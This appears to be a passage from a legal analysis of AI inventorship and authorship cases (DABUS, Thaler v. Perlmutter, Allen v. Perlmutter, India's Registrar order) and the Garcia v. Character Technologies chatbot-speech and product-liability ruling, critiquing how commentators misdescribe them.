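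The project's claim that the ruling settled a split is better supported, although the split was between panels of one court. A different panel of the Federal Patent Court, in Bundespatentgericht (2023), had dismissed Thaler's appeal over the flashing light. The project is also right that German applicants can now say openly that AI did much of the work and still satisfy the rule on naming an inventor. In *DABUS*, a German patent attorney's note, Kretschmann (2024) calls Thaler's appeal "unsuccessful". That is also accurate, since he kept what he had already won but gained nothing he appealed for.

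Part of the German court's reasoning may not last. Citing publications from 2019 to 2023, the judges wrote that, according to current scientific knowledge, no system searches for inventions without any human preparation or influence. A future applicant with evidence about a newer system could contest that statement without challenging the court's reading of the statute.

The Swiss court looked more closely at what Thaler had done (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025). It rejected his requests to name DABUS as the inventor or to name nobody. As a second fallback, he had asked to be named himself because he owned the software. The judges did not think ownership or investment makes someone an inventor, but they accepted him because he had helped to supply the data and train the system, and had received the finished results and recognised that they could be protected.

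Thaler had told the court that DABUS produced the invention without anyone setting it a problem. The judges doubted that this was technically possible but found they did not need to decide. Thaler won by being credited with an invention he had spent years attributing to his machine. By the project's own account of the facts, the Swiss result gives him credit for inventive work he did not do, which is the practice the project began by objecting to.

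The project lists Switzerland among the places that have "granted" its applications, but the Federal Administrative Court only ordered the patent office to resume examining the application with Thaler as the inventor. The court treated him as one-sixth successful and charged him 3,500 of the 4,200 francs in court costs, because he had obtained only his third choice. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), leads with the part he lost.

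According to the project, Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled against Thaler on 30 January 2025, and no further appeal is possible.

### The European Patent Office refuses the German wording

The European Patent Office (EPO) grants patents under a treaty, the European Patent Convention (EPC), and has its own boards of appeal. It had refused the DABUS applications in December 2021. The official summary of one of the two decisions, *J 0009/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS II)* (2021), reads in full: "A machine is not an inventor within the meaning of the EPC."

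Thaler tried again with a divisional application for the food container, but the EPO refused it in November 2024. According to the refusal (EPO, 2024), he argued that the owner of an AI system should have the right to the patent because the system cannot own rights. He appealed and offered the board the same German sentence that the Federal Court of Justice had accepted, which named him as the person who prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

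The board dismissed the appeal on 5 February 2026. The EPO's official abstract, *Résumé de Article 081 EPC pour la décision T0528/25 du 05.02.2026* (2026), says that Thaler had put the sentence on a form meant for applicants who are not the sole inventor. The board found that the form and the added words together left it unclear who the inventor was, and it distinguished the German case on its facts. The EPO does not check whether the named person devised the invention, according to the law firm CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office*, but it requires a clear statement of who that person is.

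The refusal is therefore narrower than it looks. Just Patent Law (2026), a patent blog, quotes the board's conclusion that applicants can in principle name an inventor for inventions developed using AI, because some human input is always involved. Citing the February decision as evidence that Europe refuses patents on AI-assisted inventions would contradict that conclusion. Thaler has already filed another divisional application.

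### How judges and commentators cite the cases

Judges have mostly cited one another's DABUS rulings for the narrow point that an inventor must be human. The German court listed judgments from Britain, Australia, the United States and New Zealand in support of it. The Australian appeal judges noted that they had reached the same result as the English Court of Appeal, but stressed that the two countries' statutes are worded differently. The English court had received a copy of Beach's judgment but still ruled against Thaler.

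Even so, the Swiss judges described some foreign rulings imprecisely. They listed the German rulings among those in which courts upheld the rejection of Thaler's applications. The German courts did refuse to accept DABUS as inventor, but the Federal Patent Court set aside the patent office's refusal and accepted Thaler's fallback request. The judges also listed the High Court of Australia, which had only declined to hear his appeal.

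Larger claims come from law firms and news outlets. Jones Day wrote that South Africa's patent office "issued DABUS" a patent, although the patent belongs to Thaler. Baker McKenzie called Beach's ruling "the first to recognise non-humans as inventors", and MinterEllison's *eInventor 2.0* said he had recognised artificial intelligence as an inventor. Both statements were fair in 2021 if read as being about the word "inventor" in the Australian Patents Act. MinterEllison added that only a legal person could hold the patent, as did *World first* (2021) by Allens, which later acted for Thaler in the appeal. But "recognise" can also suggest that Beach had given machines a legal status, which he had not. His ruling was reversed in 2022, so it is no longer good authority even on the meaning of "inventor".

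Accounts of the defeats contain similar mistakes. The Star's *AI cannot be patent 'inventor', UK Supreme Court rules in landmark case* (2023) presented the British case as one about "whether AI can own patent rights", but Thaler agreed that DABUS could own nothing and wanted the patents for himself. *Federal Court confirms that a patent applicant, owner and inventor must be a natural person*, by the Australian law firm Holman Webb, extended the 2022 ruling on inventors to applicants and owners, although companies can be both under the Australian Act.

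Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* was more accurate. The firm observed that the British case had seemed to raise the question of whether AI is a "person", but that the judges had kept to the wording of the Patents Act. The Australian appeal judges made a similar point. They thought the debate Thaler had meant to provoke was important and worthwhile, but that it had "clouded consideration of the prosaic question" of what one section and one regulation meant.

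The Baker Botts client note departs furthest from the rulings when it cites the inventor cases on whether AI can bear responsibility, a question none of the judges had to decide. The Australian appeal judges came closest to that question when they discussed a court's power to revoke a patent obtained by fraud or misrepresentation. They explained that this ground for revocation assumes the inventor stands behind the statements in the application. They asked what role the ground could have if the inventor were a machine, and left that for others to answer.

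## Thaler v. Perlmutter: can a machine be an author?

Thaler ran a copyright test case alongside the patent ones. It concerned *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture of railway tracks passing through a stone archway. In his application, he listed the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, as the author and himself only as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no human had made it. A federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in August 2023, and the appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, did the same in March 2025.

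In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Millett wrote for all three appeal judges that a copyrightable work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". Lawyers and journalists now cite the case for the claims that nobody can own AI art, that AI is only a tool, and that AI cannot bear responsibility. The judges considered a much narrower question, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no human was the author.

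### What Thaler conceded

Thaler wrote "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine" in the box for what the author had created. When the Office refused registration in August 2019, he agreed that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" and argued that the rule requiring a human author was unconstitutional and unsupported by any statute or case. He could have argued instead that he was the author because he had designed the program and set it running. He made the same concession in a second request. The Office's Review Board accepted it in 2022, so it did not investigate how the program worked or how much Thaler had contributed.

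Thaler changed his position in court, where he argued for the first time that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". The trial judge found that he had waived this argument by not raising it with the Copyright Office. She wrote that "the record designed by plaintiff" left a single question, whether a work generated autonomously by a computer can be copyrighted. Thaler answered the waiver finding with one sentence in his opening brief on appeal. The appeal judges found that this was not enough to preserve the argument, so they did not consider whether he was the author.

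Thaler told the Copyright Office that he was the program's user and programmer, but he offered those facts as reasons why he should own the copyright. He kept the machine listed as the author, as his test case required.

### How the judges read the word "author"

The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at how the rest of the Act treats authors. A copyright belongs to its author as soon as the work exists, which implies that authors can own property. The copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, a widow, widower, children or grandchildren inherit the right to cancel certain transfers. An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document. The Act also mentions authors' nationality and domicile, and it defines a joint work as one whose authors intended to merge their contributions.

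Machines do not fit these provisions. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as things people use. It defines a computer program as a set of instructions for bringing about a result, and refers to a machine's owner, who may need to have it repaired.

The judges relied on the provisions as a whole and stressed that no single one was decisive. People without children can be authors, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote books that the law forbade them to own. A few pages earlier, Millett had written that "an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author under the statute". Quoted alone, that sentence states a rule the judges went on to say they were not making.

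The judges also relied on history. The Copyright Office had required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Act. A commission that Congress set up in 1974 reported in 1978 that a computer, like a camera or typewriter, was "an inert instrument". The judges thought the report showed what people had understood in 1976, even though it came out later. They also noted that Congress did not change the authorship provisions when it amended the rules on computer programs in 1980.

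They were less careful with other courts' rulings. They correctly cited the Seventh Circuit's holding that authors must be human, but they also wrote that the Ninth Circuit had decided in *Naruto* that an author "cannot be an animal". The Ninth Circuit had decided only that an animal cannot sue under the Copyright Act.

### Why the machine did not count as an employee

Thaler's strongest argument from the text of the Act was that it already accepts some authors who are not human. When an employee writes a manual at work, the manual is a "work made for hire" and the employer "is considered the author", even if the employer is a company or a government. Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee, so the law should consider him the author of its picture.

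Thaler lost his work-made-for-hire argument three times, for different reasons. The Review Board found no contract between him and the machine. The trial judge reasoned that the picture had never qualified for copyright, so the machine had no rights to pass on to him. The appeal judges relied on the statement in the law that the employer is "considered" the author. They thought Congress chose that word because the employer is not really the author, and the law transfers to the employer the rights in something a human being wrote. A work made for hire must still be a "work of authorship", which requires a human author at the start.

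This also answers the objection that companies have no widows or lifespans either. Companies get their rights from a special provision, which has its own fixed term of 95 or 120 years and doesn't mention machines. Thaler takes the same provision as proof that Congress accepted non-human authors. The judges' reading is better, since an exception for employers would hardly be necessary if "author" already covered anything that produces a work. But their reading depends heavily on one word, and they did not have to consider a machine that the law recognised as a person.

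### What the appeal left undecided

The Copyright Office had also argued that the Constitution requires a human author, because it empowers Congress to protect the writings of "Authors". The judges declined to consider this argument because the Act was enough to decide the case. Their ruling would not prevent Congress from amending the Act to allow machine authors. The trial judge had called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright", which could suggest a more permanent rule than the appeal court's, which rests on a statute.

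The judges also left open how much a person must contribute when using AI. They wrote that the author may be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". This is dictum, and it is broad enough to cover someone in Thaler's position who had claimed to be the author. The judges knew that people disagreed about how much human contribution the Office was requiring, but called those disagreements "neither here nor there" because Thaler had listed a machine as the only author.

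The courts also did not rule on what machines may one day be able to do. Judge Millett mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who writes poetry and is as intelligent as a human being. She left such cases to Congress and the Copyright Office.

One sentence in the opinion could easily be quoted more widely than the rest: "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." A lawyer could use it in a dispute over whether a chatbot can mean what it says or intend harm. The court used it to explain why the definition of a joint work does not suit machines. Nobody had given the judges evidence about machine minds, and the result did not depend on that definition alone.

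### The petition and its supporters

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler asked the Supreme Court whether AI output can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". This shifted attention from the author to the work. He argued that the Copyright Office had added the word "human" to an Act that requires only an original work of authorship. The Act's list of things that copyright does not protect includes ideas and processes, but not machine-made works.

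His other main argument was that courts do not normally police how an artist works. He cited a 1951 appeal ruling in which the judge wrote that a copyist's poor eyesight, or a shock from a clap of thunder, might produce a new variation that the copyist could adopt and copyright. Photographers get copyright even when they were simply in the right place at the right time. Thaler pointed out that if he took photographs at random all day, he would be the author of every one.

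That is a serious objection to the Copyright Office's policy on people who use AI, but it does not apply to Thaler's own application. The photographer and the startled copyist are people who claim the result as theirs. Thaler listed a machine as the author, and he told the justices that his case was a "clean vehicle" partly because he had "specifically disclaimed a traditional authorial contribution".

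Fourteen academics, researchers and lawyers, including Yanisky-Ravid and Lessig, warned in a supporting brief (*Brief of Amici Curiae*) that without copyright, free-riders would exploit other people's investments in AI works. They thought small businesses and disabled artists would suffer most, and gave the example of Sean Aaberg, a board-game illustrator who used generative AI to continue his career after a stroke. They also listed countries, including Britain, Ireland and India, whose statutes give a person the copyright in computer-generated works. The D.C. Circuit had already said that such policy arguments were for Congress.

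Some of their legal claims are wrong. They wrote that the D.C. Circuit had deferred to the Copyright Office, contrary to *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. But Millett had quoted and applied *Loper Bright*. She used the Office's old rule as evidence of what Congress meant by "author", which gave the Office's view considerable weight without deferring to it.

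Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues also argued that an AI system could count as an author if it did the "lion's share" of the work. They said the Ninth Circuit supported this, but their footnote cites *Rearden v. Walt Disney* (2018), a California trial court's ruling about motion-capture software. As they describe the idea, copyright in a program may extend to what the program produces. That would benefit the program's owner but would not make the program an author.

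### A refusal reported as a ruling

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without endorsing either side's reading of the Act.

Some writers still reported the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case as a decision. In *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned*, carried by the Montana newspaper Ravalli Republic, Webber (2026) told marketers that the refusal was good news. The summary beneath the headline correctly states that the Court "declined to hear" the case and limits the point to purely AI-generated images, but the headline omits both qualifications. Someone who read only the headline might conclude that a designer who extensively reworks an AI image has no copyright in the result, which no court in the case decided.

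*Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026), published by Auton AI News in October, has an accurate headline but misdescribes the case elsewhere. The page's description, which search engines may show under a link, says that the Copyright Office and the Supreme Court "affirm only human-created content is copyrightable", although the Court had only let the ruling stand. The article also says the D.C. Circuit ruled that AI systems cannot "hold" copyright, but Thaler had never asked for the machine to hold it.

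Law firms have been more careful. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) tells clients that after the denial it "appears settled" that AI cannot be a recognised author. That is a reasonable prediction because the federal appeals courts in Washington and Chicago have both read the Act that way, but the denial adds little support for it. Judges elsewhere can still disagree, though an applicant anywhere in the country who names a machine as the author can expect a refusal, because the Copyright Office applies the same rule nationwide.

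### From authorship to responsibility

In a client note, Baker Botts draws a theme from the Thaler cases and the cloned-voice case that goes beyond authorship. The firm says courts treat AI as a tool, incapable of "creating, owning, or bearing responsibility for" intellectual property rights or disputes.

The three verbs need separate support. The Thaler rulings support "creating", if it means counting in law as an author or inventor. They partly support "owning", since the D.C. Circuit reasoned in part from the fact that machines have no property, which Thaler did not dispute. They provide no authority on "bearing responsibility", because neither case involved harm or a claim for compensation.

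If the Creativity Machine's picture had closely copied a living painter's work, the D.C. Circuit's ruling that the machine is not an author would not help the painter decide whether to sue Thaler, who built the program and chose its training material, or a gallery that sold prints. The Copyright Act has separate provisions on infringement. They apply to anyone who violates the owner's rights, so a publisher that prints a pirated novel is liable even though it didn't write the book.

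The judges' example of married women shows that a work's author, its copyright owner and the person legally liable can be different people. A married woman could be the author of a book without being able to own the copyright, and under the common law of the time her husband was often liable for wrongs she committed.

The painter could not collect damages from the Creativity Machine, because software is not a legal person, but the judges took that for granted. Baker Botts may therefore be right about the law, but it cites the wrong cases for it.

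The case is similarly weak support for the claim that AI is a tool. The D.C. Circuit found that the Copyright Act treats machines as tools, and used the 1978 description of computers as evidence of how people thought when Congress wrote the Act. It did not find that Thaler used the Creativity Machine as a tool. Millett wrote that the machine "made a picture", which matched what Thaler had told the Copyright Office. A judge who thought of the program as a tool would naturally ask whether the person using it was the author, but Thaler had waived the argument that he was.

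Baker Botts also gets the history wrong when it refers to the Copyright Office's "various updates to the Copyright Act". Only Congress can change the Act, and the 1973 text that Baker Botts quotes comes from the Office's own manual.

Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues also connect authorship with liability, but as a proposal. They would treat AI systems like employees and give their users or owners both the copyright and the accountability. They add that this model "may even promote accountability in other areas, like criminal and tort law". The Copyright Act's rule on works made for hire would not create that wider accountability by itself. An employer is liable for harm that employees do at work because of a separate rule of agency law, and a court would have to decide whether to extend that rule to software. Even a court that called AI a tool would have to decide whether to hold liable the company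 that made it, the business that deployed it or the person who typed the prompt.

### Allen v. Perlmutter: are 600 prompts enough?

A federal trial court in Colorado now has to consider the question the D.C. Circuit set aside. Jason Allen used Midjourney, an image generator, to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first prize in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he refined the picture through more than 600 prompts, or written instructions to the program.

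Allen applied for copyright in September 2022 without mentioning AI, but the Copyright Office had heard about the prize. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* recounts that the Office asked him to exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated. He declined, and the Office refused the whole application. It had decided similarly on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book whose author got copyright in her text and her arrangement of the pictures but not in the AI-generated pictures.

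Unlike Thaler, Allen says that he is the author. He compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court held that a photograph could be copyrighted because the photographer had arranged the scene and chosen its look. The Copyright Office had cited the same case in its first letter refusing Thaler. Both sides can use it, because the justices accepted a machine-made picture but looked for a human conception behind it. Allen has to show that his prompts determined what the picture looks like, as a photographer's choices do. The Office's position is complicated by the fact that photographers often leave a great deal to chance.

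According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, Allen asked for summary judgment in August 2025, and Edward Lee, a law professor whose articles Thaler's petition cites, filed a supporting brief the next month. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January, asked the judge to rule for the Office instead. The Office maintains that the dispute is about its human authorship rule and does not reflect hostility to AI. The case was still pending in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

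*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is only persuasive authority in Colorado, and it helps neither side much. Allen can accept that an author must be human and still win, because he named himself as the author on his application. If he loses, it may be because his prompts gave him too little control, and his case would not then support the view that using AI forfeits copyright.

### India considers Thaler as the author

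India's Copyright Act, unlike the American one, has a provision on computer-generated works, which gives authorship to "the person who causes the work to be created". Thaler applied in India in May 2022 to register the same picture, this time naming DABUS as the author. He later petitioned the Delhi High Court to make the Copyright Office decide (Delhi High Court, 2026), and the Office held three hearings between April and June.

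Thaler gave the Indian Copyright Office details that the American judges never considered. By his account, he had trained DABUS on photographs he took himself, thesaurus entries and English sentences he had selected, and short descriptions linking words to images. The system then produced the picture without a text prompt or any human intervention at that stage. The Office asked him whether DABUS had designed its own architecture, written its own code and trained itself. It also gave him the chance to name himself as the author, according to its *Copyright Office Order* (2026). He would accept that only if the Office also recognised DABUS as the generator in the register.

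The Registrar of Copyrights refused the application on 31 August 2026. He found that the picture was original even though no human intervened at the final stage. He held that DABUS could not be the author because it was not a legal person, and he rejected Thaler's comparison with companies and Hindu idols, which Indian law can treat as persons. He thought Thaler had caused the work to be created. Thyagarajan, in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, quotes his explanation that the law recognises "the mastermind behind the creation of the work", however autonomous the tool.

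Ownership was a further obstacle. Under the Indian Act the author is the first owner, so if DABUS were the author, it would have to transfer the copyright to Thaler. He accepted that it could not. The Registrar held that owning the machine did not give Thaler the copyright. He also refused to mention DABUS in the register's "Remarks" column because he thought that might indirectly give it a legal status.

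Nanda and Subramanian (2026), in *Originality Without Authorship*, approve of how the Registrar separated originality, authorship and ownership, but find a weakness in his reasoning about Thaler. The cases the Registrar relied on define a mastermind as someone with creative control over the work as a whole. Thaler built the system, supplied the material and started the process. They point out that starting a process is not the same as controlling what the finished picture looks like. Allen's case raises much the same problem, although his hundreds of prompts brought him closer to the finished picture.

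The Indian order's finding that an AI-generated picture is original and its description of AI as a tool do not transfer easily to the United States, where the Copyright Act does not define an author for computer-generated works. The Indian Copyright Office also limited its decision to the facts of this application and declined to rule on every form of AI-assisted work. The order is mixed evidence for the comparison in the American amicus brief. It suggests that a statute like India's can protect a machine-made picture, but only if the applicant is willing to name a human or other legal person as the author.

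Thaler appealed, and on 26 November 2026 Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav of the Delhi High Court asked the Registrar to respond. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that the next hearing is in March 2027. The judge has not yet said whether Thaler is right. The Registrar had left open the possibility of a remedy if Thaler corrected the form, so Thaler might have obtained the copyright simply by naming himself.

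## Garcia v. Character Technologies: is a chatbot's output speech, and is the app a product?

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for messaging chatbots that play fictional or famous characters. He died by suicide ten months later, in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had built language models.

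The defendants moved to dismiss, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims and that the app was not a "product" under product liability law. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of the motion on 21 May 2025 in her *Order* (2025). She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". She treated the app as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design, not from ideas expressed in it.

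Conway's order left open whether chatbot output is speech, but journalists, lawyers and some of the company's supporters described it as a ruling that such output is not speech. The parties settled before she could return to the question.

### Allegations that read like findings

Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, though nobody had yet tested them against evidence. According to the complaint, Sewell mostly exchanged messages with characters from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and believed that the character he had fallen in love with was real. Garcia also alleged that many of the chatbots insisted they were people and wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", and that the app displayed an ellipsis as if someone were typing.

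She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell and his mother had not witnessed it. She allowed the other claims to proceed, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She also let the founders renew their objection to being sued in Florida once Garcia had gathered evidence on that question.

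Some sentences in the order look like findings of fact when quoted alone. On negligence, Conway wrote that the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" when they made the app publicly available, but in the next sentence she concluded only that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty to take precautions. She wrote more conditionally about Google, saying that the allegations about its internal research, "if true", could support an inference that it knew the product was defective. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critique of the order, law professor Goldman points out that evidence of later safety fixes could defeat that inference.

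### The users' right to receive speech

The company argued that the chatbots' output was speech that its users had a right to receive. People cannot normally assert someone else's rights in court, but Conway noted that judges often let sellers defend their customers' access to what they sell. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a beer seller could challenge an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position, because Garcia wanted to restrict what it could supply to its users.

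This part of the order favoured the company, but it would help only if the output turned out to be speech. Goldman suggests that the company had a tactical reason to focus on its users, since claiming the chatbots' words as its own would have made it harder to deny being their publisher in a defamation case. Because the company focused on its users, Conway did not decide whether a developer has free-speech rights of its own in what its chatbot writes. Another developer could claim those rights without contradicting her.

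The company also quoted a line from Justice Scalia in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010): "The First Amendment is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers." Scalia wrote it in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, so it was not the Supreme Court's holding. Conway quoted the same line in support of listeners' rights. But it could not establish that a chatbot's output is speech. *Citizens United* was about whether the government could restrict corporations' political spending, and nobody doubted that the film at the centre of the case, which criticised a presidential candidate, was speech.

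### A talking cat in footnote 8

Conway ended her discussion of users' rights with a footnote stating that a chatbot is not a "person" and that the Bill of Rights therefore does not protect it. She cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), a decision of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose holdings she must follow.

*Miles* was about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had trained him to make sounds resembling human speech and asked the public for contributions (Bomboy, 2025, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). The city of Augusta made them buy a business licence. They paid and then sued, claiming that the licensing rule violated their freedom of speech and association. They lost because the rule was meant to raise revenue from businesses and was not directed at speech.

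The Eleventh Circuit judges wrote in a footnote that Blackie could not be considered a "person", and joked that his owners had no need to assert his rights for him because "Blackie can clearly speak for himself".

Garcia's lawyers wanted to use *Miles* for much more than Conway did. They argued that *Miles* was "a large obstacle" to the company's defence, because the company was attributing speech to something that was not a person. The company replied that the decision contained "three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote about a supposedly talking cat" and did not address listeners' rights.

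The company was right about that, since people have a right to read a book even though a book is not a person. Conway did not adopt the broader argument. She cited the cat case only for the point that a chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own, and she did so while ruling for the company on its users' rights.

*Miles* reasonably supports that limited point, at least by analogy, but the point was not in dispute. Goldman calls the footnote a "strawman" because Garcia had sued companies, which do have free-speech rights. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, or FIRE (2025), told Conway that it knew of no case in which anyone had claimed First Amendment rights for an AI system itself. Like the suit over the macaque's photographs, *Miles* was about an animal, but anyone can now cite it on the legal status of machines.

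### "Not prepared to hold"

Conway then considered whether the output was speech at all. The company compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which the Supreme Court had discussed in free speech cases. She found the comparisons inadequate. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court had explained that video games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do. Conway wanted a similar explanation of how chatbots, which use a large language model (LLM) to generate their replies, resemble protected media. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

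Garcia's lawyers argued that words count as speech only if someone intends them to convey a message. They described language models as "machines without sentience or cognition", a claim much like the D.C. Circuit's remark in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that machines lack minds. The company answered that the intent test applies to conduct, such as burning a flag, and that words are "pure speech" without having to pass it.

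Conway agreed with the company about where the test comes from. But she reasoned that because judges use the test to decide whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve protection, speech itself must also be expressive. She made no finding about whether language models think or intend anything.

Conway ended by citing a recent decision from her own district in which another judge, facing a different unsettled question, had declined to dismiss a claim "while her case is in its infancy". That citation supports reading the order as a postponement. The company had asked Conway to end the case, arguing that the output was protected speech, and she had to decide only whether the company had shown enough to win at that point.

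### Justice Barrett's unanswered questions

At this step, Conway relied most on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. The majority reasoned that compiling other people's posts into a feed can be expressive, much as editing a newspaper is.

Barrett wondered how this would apply to automated systems. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular view, the algorithm carries out the company's choice to exclude a message. She was less sure about a company that asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content. If a language model decides what is hateful, she asked, has a human being with First Amendment rights made an expressive choice? Conway thought Character.AI's output "appears more akin to the latter".

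Barrett had raised a question without answering it. She wrote only for herself, so even an answer would not have bound Conway. FIRE called the reliance on her opinion misplaced, and Goldman called it "a slender reed".

Barrett's example also differs from *Garcia* in what was disputed. People wrote the posts in her example, and she did not doubt that they were speech. She questioned whether removing them expressed anything on the company's behalf. In *Garcia* the dispute was whether the words themselves were speech, and the company was relying on its users' rights. Whether a person chose the words matters a great deal if a developer claims them as its own speech. It is less obvious why that should settle what a user has a right to read, and Conway had already accepted that the company could argue on its users' behalf.

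The comparison with video games still helps explain why it is hard to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. The writer of a video game decides what each character says. Character Technologies trained a model and set its general behaviour, but nobody at the company chose the sentences it sent to Sewell. A court deciding the question will probably have to consider how much that difference matters. Barrett's concurrence raises the issue clearly but is weak authority for any particular answer.

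### When an app is a product

Under Florida's strict product liability law, someone hurt by a defective product can recover damages without proving that the maker was careless. The standard examples of products are tangible, such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts have generally refused to extend the rule to ideas. Conway cited two cases in which courts found that a work's words, images or ideas were not products. In one, a woman blamed a video game after a player stabbed her son, and the other was about *Dungeons & Dragons* books.

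An app can both perform functions and express ideas. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial judge treated the app as a product because the claim was about how the app worked, not any idea expressed in it.

Conway sorted Garcia's complaints in a similar way. The complaints about content concerned the sexual conversations and the chatbots' remarks about suicide. The complaints about design were that the company failed to check users' ages, offered no way to report problems, programmed the chatbots with human mannerisms and provided no filter for indecent material. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

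Her product ruling is firmer than her treatment of speech, because she stated a conclusion about Florida law and applied it to the alleged facts, but it is still only persuasive authority. She used *Brookes*, a trial court decision, and a recommendation from a case against the dating app Grindr, which the parties ended before any judge adopted the recommendation. The Florida Supreme Court, which has the final word on Florida's product liability law, had not decided whether an app is a product.

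Goldman calls the distinction between design and ideas "illusory" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That goes too far for some of Garcia's claims, since a lawyer can explain what is wrong with a missing age check without quoting any messages. Goldman also argued that a lack of online age checks could not be a defect, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring them. That objection weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

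His criticism is stronger on the human mannerisms. Programming a chatbot to write "Uhm" is a design choice, but "Uhm" is also part of the text that users read. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of" the alleged design defects. Almost anything a chatbot writes is possible only because of its design, so a plaintiff could use that reasoning to turn any complaint about content into one about design. The limit she put on her conclusion should prevent this, but she did not have to say how a jury would separate content from design.

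### "Product, not speech"

One account of the order was headlined *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. "Product" leaves out the limit on that ruling, and "not speech" presents an open question as decided. The contrast is also misleading, because something can be both. A shop sells a novel as a product, and the story in it is speech. Conway limited her product ruling because she thought the app might contain "ideas or expressions". She would not have needed that limit if she had already decided that the app contained no speech.

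Other descriptions were wrong in different ways. The headline of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), a law firm's summary, is consistent with footnote 8, but it suggests that someone had claimed those rights for the chatbot. TechSpot's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected* said that chatbots do not qualify for First Amendment protection. Mealey's *Judge* (2025), a report in the legal trade press, stated that the outputs "are not protected speech" and that Google's involvement "imputes liability to it". Conway had decided neither point, and Garcia still had to prove her case against Google.

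More careful accounts appeared within days. A news report from WUFT (2025), a Florida public broadcaster, kept the words "at this stage" and mentioned that the company could assert its users' rights. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, another law firm's note, included the condition that the defect must arise from the app's design.

The company's allies had their own reason to describe the order broadly, because they wanted an immediate appeal and a far-reaching ruling would be more urgent to correct than one that postponed the question. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, supported the request because of "the ruling that generative AI outputs are not protected by the First Amendment". FIRE's brief first referred accurately to Conway's "refusal to hold" that the outputs were protected, but later argued against the consequences of "holding that LLM output is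 not speech". A lawyer suing an AI company could now quote these opponents of the order as evidence that it decided the question.

### The debate over who is speaking

Garcia's side presented the order as a step towards holding companies accountable. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, one of Garcia's lawyers, issued a statement with the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of technology. Jain welcomed the recognition of a mother's right to go to court, which accurately describes the order. She also referred to "a defective product that led to her child's death", but Garcia still had to prove that the product was defective and that it led to the death.

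Free-speech groups were more worried about what governments might do with such a ruling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that without First Amendment protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a joint brief arguing that judges who imagine a chatbot as a "thinking, speaking robot" can overlook the people whose choices shape its words.

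FIRE developed that argument further, saying that developers make expressive decisions when they train and adjust a model, and that users add their own expression through what they type. It concluded that the output is a collaboration between people, and that the law protects the process of creating speech as well as the finished words. This counters the claim that a chatbot's words have no human source, but it does not show that every reply expresses something the developer meant to say. FIRE also acknowledged that people might disagree about whether the developer's or the user's rights mattered more.

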